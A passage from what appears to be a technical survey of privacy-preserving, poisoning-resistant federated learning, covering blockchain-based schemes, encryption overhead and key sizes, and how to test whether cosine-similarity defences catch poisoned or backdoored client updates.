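*Privacy-preserving Byzantine-robust federated learning via blockchain systems* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combines a cosine check, CKKS encryption and a blockchain in a scheme called PBFL. Later papers also use these initials for any federated scheme that combines privacy with Byzantine robustness. Wu and colleagues class it as a two-server design. According to Chen and colleagues, clients in each round upload encrypted updates of length 1, and the server rejects any of the wrong length and weights the rest by FLTrust's rule, using a clean root dataset. None of these steps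 needs the blockchain, and removing it would not change any client's weight. Miao and colleagues use it to make the process transparent and help enforce its rules, because they want protection from a dishonest central server as well as from dishonest clients.

Miao and colleagues report a proof of convergence, a privacy analysis and experiments on several datasets. They say PBFL achieved the same "efficiency" as FedSGD even with a small root dataset. "Efficiency" here probably refers to how well the model learned. It can hardly mean running time, because plain FedSGD involves no encryption or waiting for blocks. Chen and colleagues rate PBFL's computational efficiency as moderate because rotations and the encrypted max(0, *x*) slow it down.

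According to Chhetri and colleagues, PBFL suits only clients with balanced data, not those with non-IID data. This is consistent with FLTrust's dependence on a representative root dataset.

Chen and colleagues also criticise PBFL for showing the server the final model, and Wu and colleagues criticise it for using one key for all the clients. A ledger can make the shared key much more dangerous. If the full uploads are on a chain that every client can read, a curious client can download them instead of having to intercept them. A scheme with one shared decryption key should therefore keep its ciphertexts off the chain.

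### Who builds the blocks in other designs

*Privacy-Preserving Approach to Edge Federated Learning Based on Blockchain* (2025) describes a scheme for edge servers, which are computers near the devices that produce the data. One central server coordinates these servers, and all of them keep copies of the blockchain.

1. The central server writes the first block, which contains the starting model, the training settings and every edge server's public signing key.
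2. Each edge server trains a model, encrypts it with CKKS, signs it and submits it as a transaction. The chain stores the whole ciphertext.
3. The central server checks the signatures, rewards the senders with credits and picks one edge server at random.
4. That edge server checks the transactions again, averages the encrypted models and builds the next block.
5. Each edge server pays a deposit. A smart contract running in trusted hardware then measures how far the server's update is from a prediction based on earlier rounds.
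6. The central server decrypts these distances and averages them over several rounds. If the edge servers fall into more than one group, it expels the group with the larger distances.

The scheme uses distance because a cosine ignores the length of an update. The published algorithm doesn't ensure that the update the contract measures matches the encrypted model on the chain. An edge server could upload a poisoned update and then give the contract an honest one, which the hardware would measure correctly. The check also comes after the averaging, so a poisoned update enters at least one global model before the central server can expel anyone. In the experiments, accuracy dipped briefly when an attack began and then recovered.

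The paper claims that its design resists a single point of failure. If the central server crashed, the records would survive but training would stop, because only the server picks the block builder and judges the distances.

The encryption has a more basic problem. The article says that each edge server has its own secret key, yet it adds the servers' ciphertexts together as if they were encrypted under the same key. In the toy version of CKKS, where numbers wrap around at 17, a ciphertext (*c*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>) decrypts to *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> · *s* under key *s*. A server with key 3 encrypts 4 as (6, 5), and a server with key 5 encrypts 3 as (10, 2). The ciphertexts add up to (16, 7), which decrypts to 3 under the first key and 0 under the second, instead of the correct total of 7. Multi-key schemes can combine such ciphertexts, but they need extra steps that the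 article doesn't describe. If the edge servers do share a key, the averaging works, but each server can read every model on the chain.

In *Blockchain-Assisted Privacy-Preserving and Robust Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), clients send encrypted updates to an edge server for checking, and the edge servers maintain a consortium chain that protects the global model updates from tampering. The defence combines secure cosine similarity with truth discovery to resist dishonest clients and dishonest edge servers.

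Because this arrangement keeps the clients off the chain, a system with 1,000 clients and ten edge servers needs only ten copies of the ledger. Clients also send only part of each update. Shen and colleagues report a substantial reduction in traffic and effective protection from targeted and untargeted attacks on both IID and non-IID data. The positions of the entries a client sends can reveal information about its data, such as which words it contains when the model has one input per dictionary word. A sparse upload therefore has to hide which entries the client chose or fix the choice in advance.

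In *ABFL* (Mei and Cui, 2023), nodes with higher honesty scores are more likely to become the agents that validate updates. Cosine similarity is used to compare each update with the agents' own updates and with a prediction from past ones. An attacker that behaves well for long enough can therefore become an agent and supply a benchmark for everyone else's updates.

Threshold encryption, in which several key holders must cooperate to decrypt, suits a ledger better than one shared key because no single reader can decrypt the updates. However, the nodes that validate blocks should not automatically hold the key shares too. If any three of four nodes can do either job, three colluding nodes can approve a false block and decrypt every update on the chain.

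### What the record can settle

A shared order of events is especially useful for a cosine-based defence. AegisFL's consistency check and random projection both require clients to fix their updates before they learn the random values. With a ledger, everyone can verify that order:

1. Each client posts a hash of its encrypted update.
2. Once the deadline has passed, the servers choose and publish the random challenge.
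3. The clients send the ciphertexts, and the servers reject any that do not match the hashes.

Posting hashes first also prevents copying. If full ciphertexts appear on the chain as they arrive, an attacker can take an honest client's upload, add an encryption of zero to disguise it, and submit it as its own. The copy scores as well as the original, even though the attacker can't read it. If the scoring rule gives long-term credit, the attacker could repeat this for many rounds and then use the credit for a poisoned update. A hash gives the attacker nothing useful to copy, provided it also covers the sender's identity.

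Because the records are signed, a client can't later deny having sent an update, and the server can't replace it unnoticed. If a client loses its deposit under the rules, the other participants can see which update and which score led to the penalty.

This evidence is reliable only if the signatures are secure. If an attacker can forge them, a ledger may permanently attribute a poisoned update to an innocent client. Sui, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on 'Lightweight Privacy and Security Computing for Blockchained Federated Learning'*, found an effective attack on the signature algorithm of a blockchain-based scheme, showed that its security theorem was invalid, and proposed a replacement.

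### What the validators cannot check

Validators can repeat the server's averaging step without the secret key. Multiplying ciphertexts by known weights and adding them gives the same result every time, so a validator with the 30 uploads and 30 weights can recompute the encrypted average and compare it with the server's.

The weights are harder to check because they depend on decrypted scores. If a server decrypts a cosine of 0.1 but reports 0.9, a validator sees only the ciphertext and the reported score. To detect the discrepancy, it needs either a proof of correct decryption or help from the key holders. Without either, the nodes can unanimously accept a false score and record it permanently on the chain.

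Consensus also cannot stop a client from poisoning the model, because a malicious client can sign a poisoned update, submit it on time and follow every rule of the ledger. *Zkfhed* (2025) acknowledges that federated learning with a blockchain still struggles to withstand poisoning attacks. The cosine rule has to detect the poisoned update, and recording its output on a blockchain does not improve detection.

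Anyone who can read the chain can see the published scores, and scores from many rounds can show how a hospital's data differs from everyone else's. Under CKKS, a reader who has the uploads, the encrypted reference and the public evaluation key can also recompute an encrypted score and compare it with the published result. Li and Micciancio's attack needs both to recover the secret key. The servers therefore have to round the scores or add enough noise to them before publishing.

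Hashing a coarse score before recording it is not enough to hide it. A cosine rounded to three decimals has only 2,001 possible values, so anyone can hash them all and find the match. The server has to hash the score together with a long random number, which it reveals only during an audit.

A blockchain also keeps a permanent record of mistakes. Chhetri and colleagues describe a scheme by Sun and colleagues that audits encrypted gradients on a second blockchain. The audit was over 92 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell to 90 per cent under a poisoning attack. With 30 clients and 100 rounds, a 10 per cent error rate would put 300 wrong verdicts on the ledger. Honest clients could lose deposits or reputation because of some of these, so a system with automatic penalties also needs a way to appeal and reverse the penalties.

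### Ciphertexts that cannot be deleted

An ordinary server can delete each encrypted update once it has computed the average, so someone who steals the secret key years later can read only the updates that somebody kept. A blockchain that stores the ciphertexts keeps every update from the first round onwards, in many places. One leaked key could then reveal every update encrypted under it, and gradient inversion might recover training data from some of them.

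Using an independent key for each round limits the damage from one stolen key to one round. But new keys don't help if someone breaks the encryption scheme itself. A large quantum computer would break Paillier, for example. CKKS rests on lattice problems that cryptographers expect to resist quantum attacks, but its parameters still have to stay secure for as long as the data is sensitive, which for medical records may be the rest of a patient's life.

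Deleting the key doesn't solve the problem either, because a future attack may not need it. The participants also can't recall copies that outsiders have downloaded from a public chain. A consortium could agree to delete old blocks, but it would have to trust every member to do so.

Recording only hashes avoids most of this. Someone who later gets the key can't use it to recover an update from the hash of its ciphertext. But a hash can't restore a lost ciphertext, so the participants need to store the ciphertexts off the blockchain until the time for disputes has passed, and then delete them.

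### Storage and fees

Cai and colleagues point out that every full node has to store the entire chain. For the digit-recognition model with 101,770 parameters, one CKKS upload takes about 9.77 MiB at a typical setting. With 30 clients, each copy of the ledger would grow as follows:

| What the chain records | One round | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every encrypted update | 293 MiB | About 29 GiB |
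| Only the encrypted average | Up to 9.77 MiB | Up to 0.95 GiB |
| A 32-byte hash of every update | 960 bytes | 96 kB |

A hospital could store a 29 GiB file, but ten hospitals would together need about 290 GiB for one small model. The 2025 edge scheme's experiments used 100 edge servers and 50 rounds. At 9.77 MiB per upload, each copy would take about 48 GiB, and 100 copies about 4.7 TiB.

On a public chain such as Ethereum, fees would rule this out much sooner. Ethereum charges for transactions in units called gas. At the end of 2025, it charged transactions that were mostly data 40 units per non-zero byte and limited each transaction to about 16.8 million units. One 9.77 MiB upload would have needed about 410 million units, spread over at least 25 transactions. Each block was limited to 60 million units, so the upload would have filled almost seven blocks. Thirty uploads would have filled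 about 205 blocks, which is the chain's entire capacity for 41 minutes.

The cost depends on gas prices and exchange rates, which change constantly. If a unit of gas costs a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency, and an ether costs $2,000, one upload costs about $820. A transaction containing only its hash needs about 22,000 units, or 4 cents. Recording 3,000 uploads would therefore cost roughly $2.5 million in full or $130 as hashes. Combining each round's 30 hashes into one would reduce the total to about $4.

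Ethereum also offers cheaper temporary storage, which nodes may delete after about 18 days. Deletion doesn't make a ciphertext safe to publish, because anyone can save a copy first.

### How long consensus takes

Throughput in the 2025 edge scheme is the number of devices divided by the time a round spends on the chain. With 100 devices, adding the check for malicious updates reduced throughput by 6 per cent, so the check took about 6 per cent of the combined time and consensus took the other 94 per cent. Consensus time also rose faster than checking time as the number of devices grew, because there were more transactions to verify and the blocks were larger. The 6 per cent does not include any slowdown from adding a blockchain to federated learning.

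In designs without a central server, communication grows quadratically when every node sends a vote to every other node, not exponentially as Wu and colleagues write. Thirty nodes exchange 870 votes in one voting phase, and 60 nodes exchange 3,540. This growth is still a good reason to let a few organisations validate blocks on behalf of many clients.

Chhetri and colleagues describe work by Wan and colleagues in which the time to convergence depended quadratically on the rate of block production. Training converged fastest at an intermediate rate, and producing blocks faster than that slowed it down.

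For a few organisations that record only hashes, the delay should be tolerable. In Akram and colleagues' 2025 test on the Secret Network, each client took about 4 seconds to submit a full update, which adds about seven minutes over 100 rounds if clients submit in parallel. The delay can be far longer if training pauses each round until a public chain finalises the block. Ethereum normally took about 13 minutes to do this at the end of 2025, which would add more than 21 hours over 100 rounds.

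### When a signed log is enough

A group can keep a tamper-evident record without a blockchain by using a transparency log. One operator maintains the list of entries and regularly publishes a signed hash of the whole list. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

The log arranges its hashes in a tree. With four entries, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes A and B together, does the same with C and D, and hashes the two results into a root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The client recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. For 3,000 updates, a proof takes at most 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

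The operator could still show different logs to different clients, so the clients have to compare the signed roots with each other. Two conflicting roots signed by the same operator prove cheating. The operator can also refuse an entry or shut the log down. The participants would notice, but they couldn't carry on without finding a new operator.

A consortium chain makes more sense when that last risk matters. Suppose five rival banks train a fraud-detection model, none will let another run the log, and they can't agree on an outsider to run it. With a rule that requires more than two-thirds of the votes, any four banks can continue if the fifth goes offline or refuses to cooperate. The banks may also want a smart contract to hold deposits, so that no single bank decides who gets the money back. This works only if the validators are independent. A chain whose blocks depend on one central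 server, as in the 2025 edge scheme, gives the banks little more than a signed log would.

Most encrypted cosine checks already depend on two servers that do not collude. These servers can keep a jointly signed log of hashes. If both sign every root and refuse to sign a conflicting history, rewriting the log requires the same collusion that would expose the clients' updates. Such a log is usually a better choice than a blockchain, unless the clients need the record to survive the loss of a server or need a neutral way to enforce payments.

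## Estimating the computing and communication overhead

Encrypting an update for the 101,770-parameter digit-recognition model increases the upload from about 0.4 MiB to nearly 10 MiB. The upload size for any other model follows from the number of parameters, the encryption scheme, the size of its modulus and, for CKKS, the ring dimension *N* (the number of coefficients in each polynomial). Running time is harder to predict because it also depends on how many comparisons the servers make and how well the software orders its operations.

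### How large an upload is

A Paillier ciphertext is a whole number that wraps around at the square of the public modulus. With a 2048-bit modulus, it has 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials with *N* coefficients each, and every coefficient wraps around at a modulus *Q*. For a model with *d* parameters, the upload in bytes is:

- Plain 32-bit numbers: 4 · *d*
- Paillier with a *b*-bit modulus: *d* · 2*b* / 8
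- CKKS with one number per slot: ⌈*d* / (*N*/2)⌉ · 2*N* · log<sub>2</sub> *Q* / 8
- CKKS with AegisFL's two coefficient encodings: 2 · ⌈*d* / *N*⌉ · 2*N* · log<sub>2</sub> *Q* / 8

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number of ciphertexts.

Chen and colleagues used *N* = 8,192 and a 200-bit modulus for AegisFL, so one ciphertext takes 2 · 8,192 · 200 / 8 = 409,600 bytes, or 400 KiB. The digit model needs 25 ciphertexts with ordinary slots (9.77 MiB) and 26 with coefficient packing (10.16 MiB). Paillier takes 49.69 MiB. All three results match Chen and colleagues' reported traffic to two decimals. The formulas also reproduce their figures for a 72,710-parameter model that recognises people's activities from phone sensors, which are 35.5 MiB for Paillier and 7.03 MiB for both kinds of CKKS packing. These figures cover one client's upload in one round. Downloading AegisFL's encrypted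 global model, which needs only one encoding, adds at most 5.08 MiB.

Apart from rounding, the ring dimension cancels out of the CKKS formula, so each parameter takes 4 · log<sub>2</sub> *Q* bits, or 100 bytes with a 200-bit modulus. The table applies the formulas to the digit model and to an image model with 11.7 million parameters, the size of ResNet-18.

| Form of the upload | Bytes per parameter | 101,770 parameters | 11.7 million parameters |
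|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 32-bit numbers | 4 | 0.39 MiB | 45 MiB |
| 64-bit masked numbers | 8 | 0.78 MiB | 89 MiB |
| CKKS, ordinary slots | 100 | 9.77 MiB | 1.09 GiB |
| CKKS, two coefficient encodings | 100 | 10.16 MiB | 1.09 GiB |
| Paillier, 2048-bit modulus | 512 | 49.69 MiB | 5.58 GiB |
| Paillier, 3072-bit modulus | 768 | 74.54 MiB | 8.37 GiB |

A hospital with a 100-megabit connection could upload the 1.09 GiB in about a minute and a half. Over 100 rounds, it would send 109 GiB, and 30 hospitals would send 3.2 TiB in total. This is feasible for a few well-connected organisations but not for phones on home wi-fi.

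Packing several parameters into one Paillier ciphertext, as the BatchCrypt method does, shrinks the upload. This packing helps more with averaging than with a cosine check, because raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies every packed number by the same factor, while an inner product needs a different factor for each entry.

Each successive multiplication enlarges the CKKS modulus, by 40 bits in AegisFL's settings. If a server also computes max(0, *x*) under encryption, using 16 successive multiplications to approximate the sign, the calculation needs about 19 levels, including those for the inner product and the weighting. This requires a modulus of about 820 bits and a ring dimension of 32,768, which increases the digit model's upload to about 45 MiB, nearly as much as with 2048-bit Paillier. Decrypting the scores avoids this overhead, which helps explain why most designs decrypt them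 despite the leak.

### How long one inner product takes

Chen and colleagues timed an inner product of two digit-recognition models on a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and 16 GB of memory. It took 797 milliseconds under ordinary CKKS and 34 milliseconds under their own packing, which they report as a 24-fold speed-up.

The ordinary version took 797 / 25 = 31.9 milliseconds per ciphertext for the digit model and 577 / 18 = 32.1 milliseconds for the activity model, which fills 18 ciphertexts. The nearly equal times are consistent with the suspicion that the software rotated each ciphertext separately.

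Computing a mean needs the same rotations but no multiplication of two ciphertexts, and it took 727 milliseconds, or about 29 per ciphertext. The remaining 70 milliseconds must be the 25 multiplications, at 2.8 milliseconds each. If the server added the 25 products first and rotated only the total, it would need

25 · 2.8 + 29 = 99 milliseconds

AegisFL's own timing implies 34 / 13 = 2.6 milliseconds per multiplication, which would reduce the total to about 95 milliseconds. By these estimates from the published timings, AegisFL's advantage falls from 24-fold to about threefold.

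Most of that threefold advantage comes from fitting twice as many numbers into each ciphertext, which halves the multiplications. For the 11.7-million-parameter model, one set of rotations adds little time. Ordinary CKKS would take about 8 seconds per inner product and AegisFL 3.7, while rotating every ciphertext would take 91. A designer with a working CKKS system may therefore gain more from reordering the additions than from changing the encoding.

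### Comparing clients with a reference or with each other

A cosine with a reference direction takes two inner products per client, one for the length and one for the comparison. For *n* clients, that makes 2*n*. Comparing all pairs takes *n* lengths and *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 comparisons, or *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 inner products in total. With AegisFL's time of 34 milliseconds for the digit model and the estimated 3.7 seconds for the image model, the server's work per round would be:

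| Clients | Rule | Inner products | Digit model | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One reference | 20 | 0.7 seconds | 1.2 minutes |
| 10 | All pairs | 55 | 1.9 seconds | 3.4 minutes |
| 30 | One reference | 60 | 2 seconds | 3.7 minutes |
| 30 | All pairs | 465 | 16 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 100 | One reference | 200 | 7 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 100 | All pairs | 5,050 | 2.9 minutes | 5.2 hours |

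The times leave out encryption, decryption and the final weighting. A server with many processor cores could compute the inner products in parallel, since they don't depend on one another.

Zhang and colleagues measured this growth directly, using secret sharing between two servers instead of homomorphic encryption. They ran FLAME, which compares all pairs of clients, on a ResNet-18 model with about 11 million parameters, first on the full models and then on models shortened by random projection. Adding their setup and online times gives these totals for one round:

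| Clients | Pairs | Full models | Projected models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 352 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 28 | 1,082 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 16 | 120 | 3,884 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 32 | 496 | 14,840 seconds | 133 seconds |
| 64 | 2,016 | Over 30,000 seconds | 349 seconds |
| 128 | 8,128 | Over 30,000 seconds | 961 seconds |

Each doubling of the number of clients roughly tripled or quadrupled the time with full models. With projected models, the time at first slightly more than doubled, because the servers still had to project every client's full model, and that work grows in proportion to the number of clients. Comparing pairs of models took a larger share of the time as the number of clients grew. At 128 clients, the online phase took 88 seconds for ResNet-18 and 76 seconds for a network with one-fortieth as many parameters.

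Projection reduced traffic even more. For 32 clients, the two servers exchanged about 17,200 GB in one round with full models and 3.7 GB with projected ones. Sending the larger amount over a 10-gigabit link would take nearly four hours. About 99 per cent of that traffic comes from the setup phase, which the servers can run before the clients' models arrive but must repeat for every round.

A public reference would help even without projection. If both servers know the reference, each can compute its inner product with their own share without exchanging messages. Only the 32 lengths then need secure multiplication, instead of 528 inner products. If inner products take up nearly all the running time, the four-hour round would shrink to about 15 minutes. Kasyap and colleagues' tests with 200 clients also suggest that a reference reduces overhead, since Krum generated about 50 times as much traffic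 as FLTrust.

### Traffic between the servers

Traffic between the two servers can exceed the clients' total upload. In ShieldFL, the first server masks whole encrypted vectors and sends them to the second for each comparison. Wu and colleagues count about ten Paillier ciphertexts per parameter, per client per round, for the privacy-preserving defence. Qin and colleagues count about six for the traffic between the servers. By these counts, the digit model with a 2048-bit modulus generates 298 to 497 MiB per client per round, on top of the 49.69 MiB upload.

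Wu and colleagues' replacement needs far less communication. If an update fills *τ* ciphertexts, their formula gives 2*τ* + 4 ciphertext-sized messages per client per round. At their suggested settings, the digit model's update fills 50 ciphertexts of 28 KiB each, so the servers exchange about 2.8 MiB per client per round.

Nearly all of this communication comes from the length check, in which the first server sends every masked ciphertext separately. In the cosine step, it adds the masked products first and sends only their sum. Doing the same in the length check would reduce the number of ciphertexts from 2*τ* + 4 to 6, or 168 KiB, regardless of model size. For 11.7 million parameters, this would save more than 300 MiB per client in each round. The change has no obvious drawback, since the second server would also receive fewer masked values.

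### What compression saves and what it adds

Qin and colleagues tested their masked version of FLTrust with 100 clients, 10 of whom took part in each round, on an AMD Threadripper 3970X processor with 128 GB of memory. An NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti graphics card accelerated model training. Their three image models had 0.27, 3.2 and 11.2 million parameters. For the encrypted length calculation, they kept one in every 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions, respectively.

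Compression reportedly cut traffic between the servers by a factor of about 17, and the formula for that traffic shows why. For ten clients and a modulus of *κ* bits, the uncompressed version sends about 21 · *d* · *κ* bits. Keeping one dimension in 100 reduces this to 1.2 · *d* · *κ*, which is 17.5 times less. Most of the remaining traffic is one full-length vector of combined masks, which the first server needs to unmask the average and which stronger compression can't remove.

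Compression removes between 99 and 99.99 per cent of the modular exponentiations, the slow operations behind Paillier arithmetic, but Qin and colleagues found that computing was only 25 to 35 times faster. Other work must therefore take up most of the time in the compressed version.

The estimate should include the projection, which Qin and colleagues call negligible because an ordinary multiplication takes 0.00005 milliseconds, compared with 2.9 milliseconds for an exponentiation. But computing each compressed entry for the largest model takes 11.2 million ordinary multiplications, which would last 0.56 seconds at that speed, or about 190 times as long as one exponentiation. Projecting ten clients' updates to 1,120 dimensions takes 125 billion multiplications, which would last 1.7 hours. The real delay was surely much shorter, because optimised code or a graphics card would multiply far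 faster. The projection matrix has 12.5 billion entries and would fill about 50 GB as 32-bit numbers, unless the servers regenerate it from a seed in pieces.

If the second server prepares the encrypted masks in advance without knowing which 10 of the 100 clients will take part in a round, it has to prepare masks for all 100 and waste 90 per cent of the work. Choosing the participants for every round before training starts would avoid this, but some of them may be offline when their turn comes.

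### Comparing schemes at equal security

Shorter keys make any scheme faster, so schemes should be compared at the same security level. The usual target is 128 bits, meaning that the best known attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Wu and colleagues put the matching Paillier modulus at 3,072 bits. The traffic that Chen and colleagues report for Paillier fits a 2,048-bit modulus, which cryptographers usually rate at 112 bits, so their comparison with CKKS favoured Paillier, the older scheme. At 3,072 bits, the digit model's upload under Paillier grows from 49.69 to 74.54 MiB, and CKKS's advantage rises from about 5-fold to nearly 8-fold.

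For CKKS, security depends on the ring dimension and the modulus together. A larger modulus makes attacks easier, and a larger ring dimension makes them harder. The homomorphic encryption standard of 2018 allows at most these moduli for 128-bit security, with secret keys made of −1, 0 and 1:

| Ring dimension | Largest total modulus |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 54 bits |
| 4,096 | 109 bits |
| 8,192 | 218 bits |
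| 16,384 | 438 bits |

The total modulus size has to include the extra modulus *P* that CKKS uses to convert a product back into an ordinary ciphertext, because the public key for that conversion is defined modulo *P* · *Q* and an attacker can target that key instead of the ciphertexts.

Wu and colleagues propose a ring dimension of 2,048 and a 56-bit modulus for 128-bit security. The modulus is already 2 bits over the limit for that dimension, and they don't give the size of *P*. If *P* also has 56 bits, the total is 112, which exceeds even the 109-bit limit for a ring dimension of 4,096. They would then have to shorten *P* to 53 bits or use a ring dimension of 8,192.

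Doubling the ring dimension hardly affects traffic, because each ciphertext doubles in size but clients send half as many. The digit model's upload stays at about 1.4 MiB, or doubles to 2.7 MiB if clients put one real number in each slot instead of two. Even then, it is less than a third of AegisFL's, mainly because the modulus is much smaller. The smaller modulus also leaves less precision. A product of two ciphertexts has to fit into 56 bits, so clients can scale their numbers by at most about 2<sup>27</sup>, compared with 2<sup>40</sup> in AegisFL.

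It is also unclear whether AegisFL's 200 bits include *P*. If they don't, a typical 60-bit *P* brings the total to 260, over the limit of 218. They probably do, because two 40-bit levels, a 60-bit base and a 60-bit *P* add up to exactly 200, and the SEAL library that Chen and colleagues used has an example with those settings. If so, the scheme meets the standard, but clients' ciphertexts wrap around at only 140 bits. The reported traffic would then be too high, and the digit model's upload with ordinary slots would be 6.84 MiB instead of 9.77.

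Qin and colleagues' experiments use the weakest keys. They set the security parameter to 512 and time exponentiations on 1,024-bit numbers. Paillier computes modulo the square of its public modulus, so that modulus must have 512 bits. Anyone who can factor it can decrypt everything encrypted with it, and researchers factored a 512-bit number of this type in 1999.

Longer keys are much harder to break. The usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring numbers this large, implies that factoring a 1024-bit modulus takes about 7.5 million times as much work as factoring a 512-bit one, and that a 2048-bit modulus takes about a billion times as much as a 1024-bit one. A better factoring method would shrink these margins, and a 2048-bit key is still shorter than the 3072 bits that Wu and colleagues give for 128-bit security.

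In Qin and colleagues' scheme, the first server receives the public modulus and the encrypted masks, so it could take as long as it needed to factor the modulus. Once it had done so, it would learn each client's whole update, or only about 1,120 combinations of the update's 11.2 million entries if compression is used.

The short key also makes the running times too low. With ten clients and 1,120 dimensions, the formula gives about 11,200 exponentiations per round while the clients wait, or 33 seconds at 2.9 milliseconds each. A 3072-bit modulus is six times as long, which makes each schoolbook multiplication about 36 times slower and turns the 33 seconds into roughly 20 minutes on one core. The encryptions that the second server prepares in advance would slow down by a factor of about 216, because their exponents grow as well. ShieldFL would also slow down, so the ranking of the two schemes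 should not change. But a hospital planning a real system should measure both again with full-length keys and the number of cores it intends to buy.

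## Testing whether poisoned updates are caught

A model's final accuracy can be high even when an encrypted check has let poisoned updates through. Chen and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model with 30 clients, 12 of which were planting a backdoor. With plain averaging, the model classified 95.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent when there were no attackers. It also gave the attackers' chosen answer for 99.3 per cent of the images containing the backdoor's trigger.

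### What to measure

A test of a defence should report these numbers round by round:

- accuracy on ordinary inputs, with and without attackers
- accuracy on the class that the attackers target
- the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs that get the attackers' answer, next to the same rate for a model trained without attackers
- the attackers' share of the total weight, next to their share of the clients
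- how much weight each honest client loses

The attack success rate can be as misleading as accuracy. *Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven aggregation rules on medical images while attackers mislabelled one class. Accuracy on that class ranged from 33 per cent under plain averaging to 61 per cent under the best rule, but the attack success rates all lay between 8.9 and 10.5 per cent. Most of the damage was in wrong answers other than the one the attackers wanted, which the success rate does not count.

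A clean model sometimes gives the attackers' answer. If a backdoor test uses images of all ten digits, about 10 per cent of them already belong to the target class, so a success rate of 12 per cent may mean that the backdoor failed almost completely.

The attackers' share of the weight matters because many cosine rules never exclude any clients, so they have no detection rate. If 12 of 30 clients are malicious, plain averaging gives them 40 per cent of the weight, so a defence that leaves them with 35 per cent has hardly worked, even if the model remains accurate.

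### Which runs to make

The first run should have no attackers, to show how much accuracy the defence loses when every client is honest. In Chen and colleagues' digit test without attackers, ShieldFL's rule reached 93.4 per cent accuracy and plain averaging reached 95.3, even though every client had the same kind of data.

The next run repeats this under encryption with the same random seed. The scores should be compared as well as the accuracy because, for instance, a packing mistake that gives an honest client's update the wrong length might remove a few clients and barely change the final model.

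The attack runs then need to cover several percentages of malicious clients. Forty per cent is a common upper setting, but in a large consumer system it would mean hijacking millions of phones. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats up to 5 per cent as practical, and *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) includes many tests with 1 per cent. In a federation of ten hospitals, however, a single malicious hospital makes up 10 per cent of the clients.

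The test data should also range from identical across clients to very different. Researchers often use a Dirichlet distribution to draw each client's mix of classes at random. When its parameter *α* is 100, the mixes are nearly equal. When *α* is 0.1, most of a client's examples come from one or two classes. A Dirichlet split can also vary how much data each client has. The threat-detection experiments did this with *α* = 1, which is much easier on a cosine check than varying the classes.

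Testing seven attacks, four proportions of attackers, three data splits and three random seeds under two rules (the defence and plain averaging) takes 504 training runs, which is too many to do under encryption. A sensible compromise is to do them all in plaintext and repeat a few under encryption, including those where the defence came closest to failing.

### Which attacks a cosine should catch

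The table assumes that the server has a clean reference direction.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Cosine with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | An honest update multiplied by −1 | Negative, if the honest score was positive |
| Random noise | Random numbers | About 0 |
| Scaling | Any update multiplied by a large number | Unchanged |
| Label flipping | An update trained on wrong labels | Depends on how many labels are wrong |
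| A Little Is Enough | The honest average plus a small shift that all attackers share | Often higher than an honest client's |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | The honest average plus the largest shift that keeps normal distances | Like an honest client's, or negative |
| Backdoor | A useful update that also teaches the trigger | Close to an honest client's |

Cosine similarity detects sign flipping well, but detecting scaling requires the separate length check. The length check alone is often enough to detect random noise. Chen and colleagues' attackers drew every entry of their updates from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, which gives an update of 101,770 parameters a length of about 319.

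Papers use "label flipping" for different attacks. Chen and colleagues' attackers relabelled every digit, turning 0 into 9, 1 into 8 and so on, while Che and colleagues' attackers mislabelled only one class. As a rough model, suppose each of ten classes contributes one part of the update, and the parts are equally long and perpendicular. Mislabelling all ten classes might reverse the whole update, giving a cosine of −1 with the honest update. Reversing one part gives (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, which an honest client with unusual data could easily score. A defence that catches attackers who mislabel every class may therefore miss those who mislabel only one.

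A backdoor can be even harder to detect. According to Che and colleagues, a targeted attack can occupy a tiny fraction of a large model's entries, where the honest entries mask it. If the harmful part of an update is perpendicular to the honest part and one-fifth as long, adding it lowers the update's cosine similarity with the honest part only from 1 to 0.98.

### Small shifts that score better than honest updates

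In A Little Is Enough (Baruch et al., 2019), attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter. They all send the mean shifted by *z* standard deviations, where *z* is small. Each entry looks ordinary, but the shifts add up because they are all in the same direction.

The following hand calculation shows how much a cosine check may reward this. Suppose every honest update has a shared part of length *m*, which points along the reference, and an individual part of length *b*, which is perpendicular to the reference and to the other clients' parts. The cosines are then

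honest client: *m* / √(*m*² + *b*²)

attacker: *m* / √(*m*² + *z*²*b*²)

The attacker scores higher than an honest client for any *z* below 1. With *m* = *b* = 1 and *z* = 0.3, an honest client scores 0.71 and an attacker 0.96. If the clients' data is less alike and *b* rises to 2, the honest score falls to 0.45, while the attacker still scores 0.86. FLTrust would then give 20 attackers among 100 clients 32 per cent of the total weight, so the defence would increase their influence.

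Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max attack, from 2021, makes the shift as large as possible while keeping the attacker's update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead limits the sum of the squared distances from the attacker's update to the honest ones. In the same model, Min-Max allows a shift of length *b*, and Min-Sum allows slightly less.

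The direction of the attackers' shift determines whether a cosine check catches them. If they shift sideways, they score the same as honest clients. If they shift by *b* directly against an average of length *m*, their update has a component of *m* − *b* along the reference. With *m* = 1 and *b* = 2, both this component and the cosine are −1. A cosine check can therefore pass a Min-Max test only because the attackers shifted backward, so a fair test must also include sideways shifts.

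### What the encrypted schemes have shown

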